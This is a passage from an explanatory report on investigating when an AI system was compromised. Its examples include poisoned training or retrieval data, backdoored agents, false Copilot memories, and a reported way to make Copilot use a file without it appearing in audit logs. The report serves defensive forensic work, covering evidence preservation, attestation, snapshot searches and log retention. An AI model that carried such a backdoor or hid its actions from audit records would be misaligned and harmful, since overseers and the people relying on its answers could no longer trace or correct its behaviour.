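Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can already use ordinary records, such as test results, audits, user feedback, backups and version histories, to find out when abnormal behaviour first occurred. Searching large training sets for tampering requires adapting existing methods, and answering most questions about the model itself requires new ones. The researchers therefore suggest starting with the ordinary records and examining the model only as a last resort. If the purchasing firm had asked its assistant the same twenty supplier questions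 every month, the saved answers might have shown when the problem began without special forensic work.

### Collecting evidence before it disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-level order for AI systems. This report adds the last column below to apply their scheme to delayed compromises.

| Level | Evidence | Chance of recovering it | Date it could help fix |
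|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: calculations in progress on the AI chips | Very low without equipment installed beforehand | Activation |
| 2 | Context window: everything the model received for one answer | Low unless the operator logged it | Activation |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Depends on a capture program running at the time | Activation |
| 4 | Host memory: the state of the program that runs the model or agent | Possible in principle, but tools are poor | Activation |
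| 5 | Logs of requests, responses and routing | Good if logging was on | Activation |
| 6 | Document store and embeddings | Good, but the contents keep changing | Insertion, incorporation |
| 7 | Agent action records and saved memory | Good where the software keeps them | Insertion, activation |
| 8 | Model checkpoints and weights | Good for whoever holds them | Incorporation |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model was made | Good for the original developer, often impossible for others | Insertion, incorporation |

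In the purchasing case, the first four levels would contain nothing from January by the time anyone noticed the problem. Those levels would matter more for a backdoor that stores its count of trigger appearances in the running program. Evidence of the insertion date is mostly in the lower levels, which a team can copy later in the day.

Logs are more urgent than their place in the order suggests. A system that deletes logs after 90 days removes the oldest entries first, which are the closest to the insertion date. Each day the firm waits, it loses another day of log entries from early March, so it should suspend routine deletion within the first hour.

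Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the organisation first harmed by an incident often cannot reach the evidence that best explains it. They call this the "volatility reachability inversion". The victim may hold some of the short-lived evidence, but rarely the weights or training data.

In an invented case that illustrates the problem, a financial firm's assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern but can't tell whether it comes from the model or its inputs, and the provider has since updated the model.

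The three parties could also establish different dates. A provider with good manifests can say when the poisoned examples arrived and which models learned from them, but it may have no access to a customer's document store. The deploying firm can date uploads, index updates, memory writes and retrievals, but if it rents the model, it may know only when it started using a particular version name. An outside investigator begins with dated transcripts and complaints, which show that activation had happened by a certain day, and needs records from the other two to establish anything earlier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise requesting these records early, and note that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing them.

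They describe their procedure as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has evaluated it across a set of real investigations. Staeves and colleagues tried their own catalogue of evidence on one real case, the US investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. All 30 AI-related items in the public file fit the catalogue, and most of them were policies and procedures. The case involved no poisoning, so it does not show whether the procedure or the catalogue would help investigators find an insertion date.

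### Tying an answer to a particular model

To rerun a question from 20 May, a team has to know which model answered it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify model version attestation as a missing tool for this. They define it as a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved data and serving conditions that produced it.

The name of a rented model is not enough to establish the start date. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested a more detailed identifier, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with each answer to indicate the configuration behind it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six model names, four of which were dated versions that customers would expect to stay the same. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different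 fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers from any name. OpenAI has since marked the feature as deprecated.

A new fingerprint does not necessarily mean a new model, because the provider may have changed only its hardware or server software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored one of the same dated versions from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its output. The results don't conflict, because the periods differ. An investigator who treated every new fingerprint as a possible compromise would still have too many dates to check.

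Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method, in which the provider runs the model in a protected part of the computer that measures the model files and settings loaded into it. The hardware then signs each answer with a key tied to those measurements. Any change to the model or its settings changes the measurements, so an auditor can detect it without seeing the weights. The method requires the provider's cooperation and considerable engineering, and it fails if a dishonest provider controls the whole attestation system.

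Researchers have built or designed parts of such a system:

- **Checking the files.** The prototype in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) compares the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, with fixed hashes before it loads the model.
- **Linking a model to its training data.** *PAL\*M* (2026) defines measurements that tie a dataset and training settings to the resulting model, and a model to a single response. An investigator could use them for both the incorporation date and the activation date.
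- **Protecting the recorded result.** *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment in which nobody could substitute a different outcome without invalidating the signature. It used an artificial agent record and a label in place of a real model file. It also does not let anyone reproduce the answer by running the model again.
- **Recording changes around the model.** *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a signed log of changes to filters and sampling settings, since these can alter answers even when the weights stay the same.

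### Microsoft's audit record for memory

Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, adds an event to the organisation's audit log when a memory changes. Analysts can find this in Microsoft's Defender and Sentinel security tools as a field called MemoryUpdated. Microsoft says it aims to let analysts trace a memory from the content Copilot read, through what Copilot saved, to the later conversations the memory influenced.

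The event shows only when the memory changed, so analysts also need Copilot's record of ordinary conversations to find a document Copilot read earlier. According to Microsoft, that record lists the files and emails Copilot used for each answer and marks any in which it detected an injected instruction. The record can also include the model's name and version, but it identifies messages by number and doesn't include their text. An analyst could start from a suspicious memory and work backwards through the documents Copilot had read for that user.

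Administrators can also search the memories themselves, which Copilot keeps in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox. If they found one false memory, they could search other users' mailboxes for the same text.

These records have gaps. According to a Microsoft help page current in May 2026, memory actions created no entries in Purview, Microsoft's compliance system, so the new event may not help date older memories. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* shows two sample records from December 2023, and neither gives a model version. Current records may be more complete, but a company should check its own before relying on that field.

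Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. In August 2025, Zack Korman published a way to make Copilot use a file without naming it in the audit log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Microsoft has fixed this. Investigators of an incident that predates the fix can't assume that a file missing from the log wasn't involved.

An agent may also rewrite a memory, in which case investigators need the earlier wording. Microsoft (2026) said in an August roadmap entry that it planned to release a feature in September that would let administrators keep old versions of memories for investigations.

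### Searching saved snapshots

A team can narrow down the start date before it finds the cause if it has saved copies of the system and knows a question that produces the bad behaviour. Suppose the purchasing firm had saved its document store, index and model every week from 11 January. By 3 June it would have 21 snapshots, the latest from 31 May.

The team could load snapshots on an isolated machine and ask each one about the supplier's safety check, starting with the middle one. If that snapshot gives the bad advice, the problem began there or earlier; otherwise it began later. Each test eliminates about half the remaining possibilities. Five tests can distinguish 32 possibilities, so 21 snapshots need at most five.

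| Test | Snapshot | Result | Possible dates for the first affected snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 March | Bad advice | 11 January to 22 March |
| 2 | 15 February | Bad advice | 11 January to 15 February |
| 3 | 25 January | Bad advice | 11 to 25 January |
| 4 | 18 January | Bad advice | 11 or 18 January |
| 5 | 11 January | No bad advice | 18 January |

Each test needs several trials, because an affected model may not give the bad advice every time. If it does so in 30% of trials, the chance that 13 independent trials all miss it is

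0.7^13 ≈ 0.0097,

or just under 1%. Five tests of 13 trials make 65 trials in all. The errors add up, however. This search tests four affected snapshots, and the chance of missing the problem in at least one of them is nearly 4%. With 18 trials per snapshot, the chance of any such error stays below 1% even if all five snapshots are affected.

Rarer behaviour takes many more trials to detect. Each snapshot needs 56 trials if the behaviour has an 8% chance of appearing in each one, and 459 if the chance is 1%. The results of Hu and colleagues imply a rate of roughly 8% for their backdoored agent.

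This places the start date between the last clean snapshot, on 11 January, and the first affected one, on 18 January. The team can then compare the two copies of the document store and examine only what changed that week. The false note will be among the changes, even though the server move later altered its date.

Strictly, the interval applies to the incorporation date. A snapshot saved late on 12 January would have contained the note but still given good advice, because the index did not include the note until the next day. The delay is short here, but with training data it could be months, and a developer who restored the last model that behaved well might retrain it on the same poisoned files.

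The search also depends on three assumptions:

- **The team knows the trigger.** The test question has to produce the bad behaviour in every affected snapshot. If a backdoor's count restarts in each copy, every snapshot may look clean.
- **The test is stable.** The team must use the model that was in service at the time of each snapshot. If it used the April model throughout, even the clean document store of 11 January would appear to be affected. The team also needs to know how often a clean system makes the same mistake. At a rate of 2%, 13 trials would produce at least one bad answer about 23% of the time, so a single bad answer would not be enough to call a snapshot affected.
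- **The poison stays once inserted.** If someone removed the note in February and uploaded it again in March, the search could settle on March. Testing all 21 snapshots would reveal the gap. It would take 273 trials instead of 65, which is affordable for a short question but less so for an agent task that runs for an hour.

If the team has already found the note, they can search for it in each copy of the document store. This is quicker than questioning the assistant and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

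### When the trigger is unknown

A clean test result means little if the team has no question that produces the bad behaviour. The team can instead list every dated change to the documents, model and settings, and look for a possible cause among them. It can also replay real past questions on neighbouring snapshots and read the answers that differ. If the team has the model's files, the scanner Microsoft described in February 2026 might suggest triggers to test.

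For a rented model, the team could use records from outside monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted model services every hour and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities normally fluctuate slightly. A large, lasting shift suggests that the service has changed, and the team can date the change to within a day or so by comparing measurements from consecutive days. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes. They estimate that the monitoring costs 14 cents a year for each service.

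The method doesn't need the trigger, because fine-tuning tends to alter a model's response even to unrelated input. In laboratory tests on altered copies of open models, it detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The dates it produces are only leads, because it can't distinguish poisoning from a routine update or new hardware. The two providers that replied to the researchers' questions would not give details of the suspected changes. The method would also probably miss a false document, which is unlikely to affect the answer to an unrelated input such as "x".

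Someone also has to start monitoring before the incident, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through a large marketplace returned the probabilities needed for it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also looks for inexpensive ways for ordinary customers to detect changes.

If none of this produces a date, the team should report how far back its records go and say that the compromise may have started earlier. On 3 June, the purchasing firm should give the start date as "on or before 20 May, with no logs from before 5 March".

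### What to keep and for how long

Keeping all records forever would make investigations easier, but it would cost money and mean storing more private information. CoSAI advises organisations to set their retention periods when they design a system and to allow for limited resources.

A rough calculation shows that storage isn't the main problem for a firm like this one. Suppose its assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, and each answer needs 1 kilobyte for a provenance record or 50 kilobytes for a full transcript with the retrieved passages. In a year, the provenance records would take about 0.4 gigabytes and the transcripts about 18 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 21 weekly copies would take 336 gigabytes. But the firm changed its model only once, so it could save just the two versions, in 32 gigabytes. Developers who train large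 models on web data face much higher storage costs and may have to choose which checkpoints and raw files to keep.

Privacy is a better reason to delete transcripts. Microsoft already partly separates the two kinds of record. It lets organisations set retention policies for prompts and responses, and it keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default. After deleting the transcripts, the purchasing firm could still use the smaller records to list everyone who received an answer based on the false note, but it would have to ask them what the answer said and what they did about it. The smaller records are also personal data, because they show who asked something and when. Removing the names would protect staff, but the firm could not then warn the people affected.

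An intruder with administrator access might alter or delete the records. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The firm should regularly send the latest hash to a system that the same administrators can't change, because an intruder could otherwise recalculate the whole chain. These measures can reveal changes to existing entries, but not events that the software never logged or a false source that it recorded at the time.

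An accurate record of origin doesn't make an item safe either. The upload record for the false note would correctly name the contractor's account, just as the signatures on the malicious Red Hat packages named the system that published them. Attestation could likewise prove that the April model answered a question on 20 May, but not that the model had learned only true statements. The records help because, once someone discovers a bad item, the team can use them to find its date and everything else from the same source.

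Retention periods should therefore depend on how long a compromise could plausibly stay dormant, and not on a standard figure such as 90 days:

retention = plausible dormancy + time to notice + time to investigate.

If the purchasing firm renews most supplier contracts once a year, a false note could go unused for 12 months before someone asks a question it affects. Adding two months to notice the problem and three to investigate it gives a retention period of 17 months, unless the law requires a longer one.

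| Material | Suggested retention at the purchasing firm |
|---|---|
| Upload and memory write records | As long as the item or anything made from it is in use, then another 17 months |
| Retrieval records and index histories | 17 months |
| Training manifests and model versions | As long as the model or any model trained from it is in use, then another 17 months |
| Weekly copies of the document store | 17 months, perhaps thinned to monthly copies after the first six |
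| Full transcripts | 90 days, unless an investigation needs them or the firm trains on them |

Thinning the copies saves space but makes the snapshot search less precise, since it would place the start of an old compromise within a month instead of a week. Transcripts used in training need the exception because nobody can use a manifest of deleted conversations to retrain without the bad ones. If the firm isn't willing to keep those conversations, it should reconsider training on them.

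Records of an item's origin need the longest retention because the item can cause harm for as long as it exists. Copilot's default settings may not meet this standard. Copilot keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, so if the audit event for that memory expires after 180 days, a false memory can remain in use after the record of when it was saved is gone.
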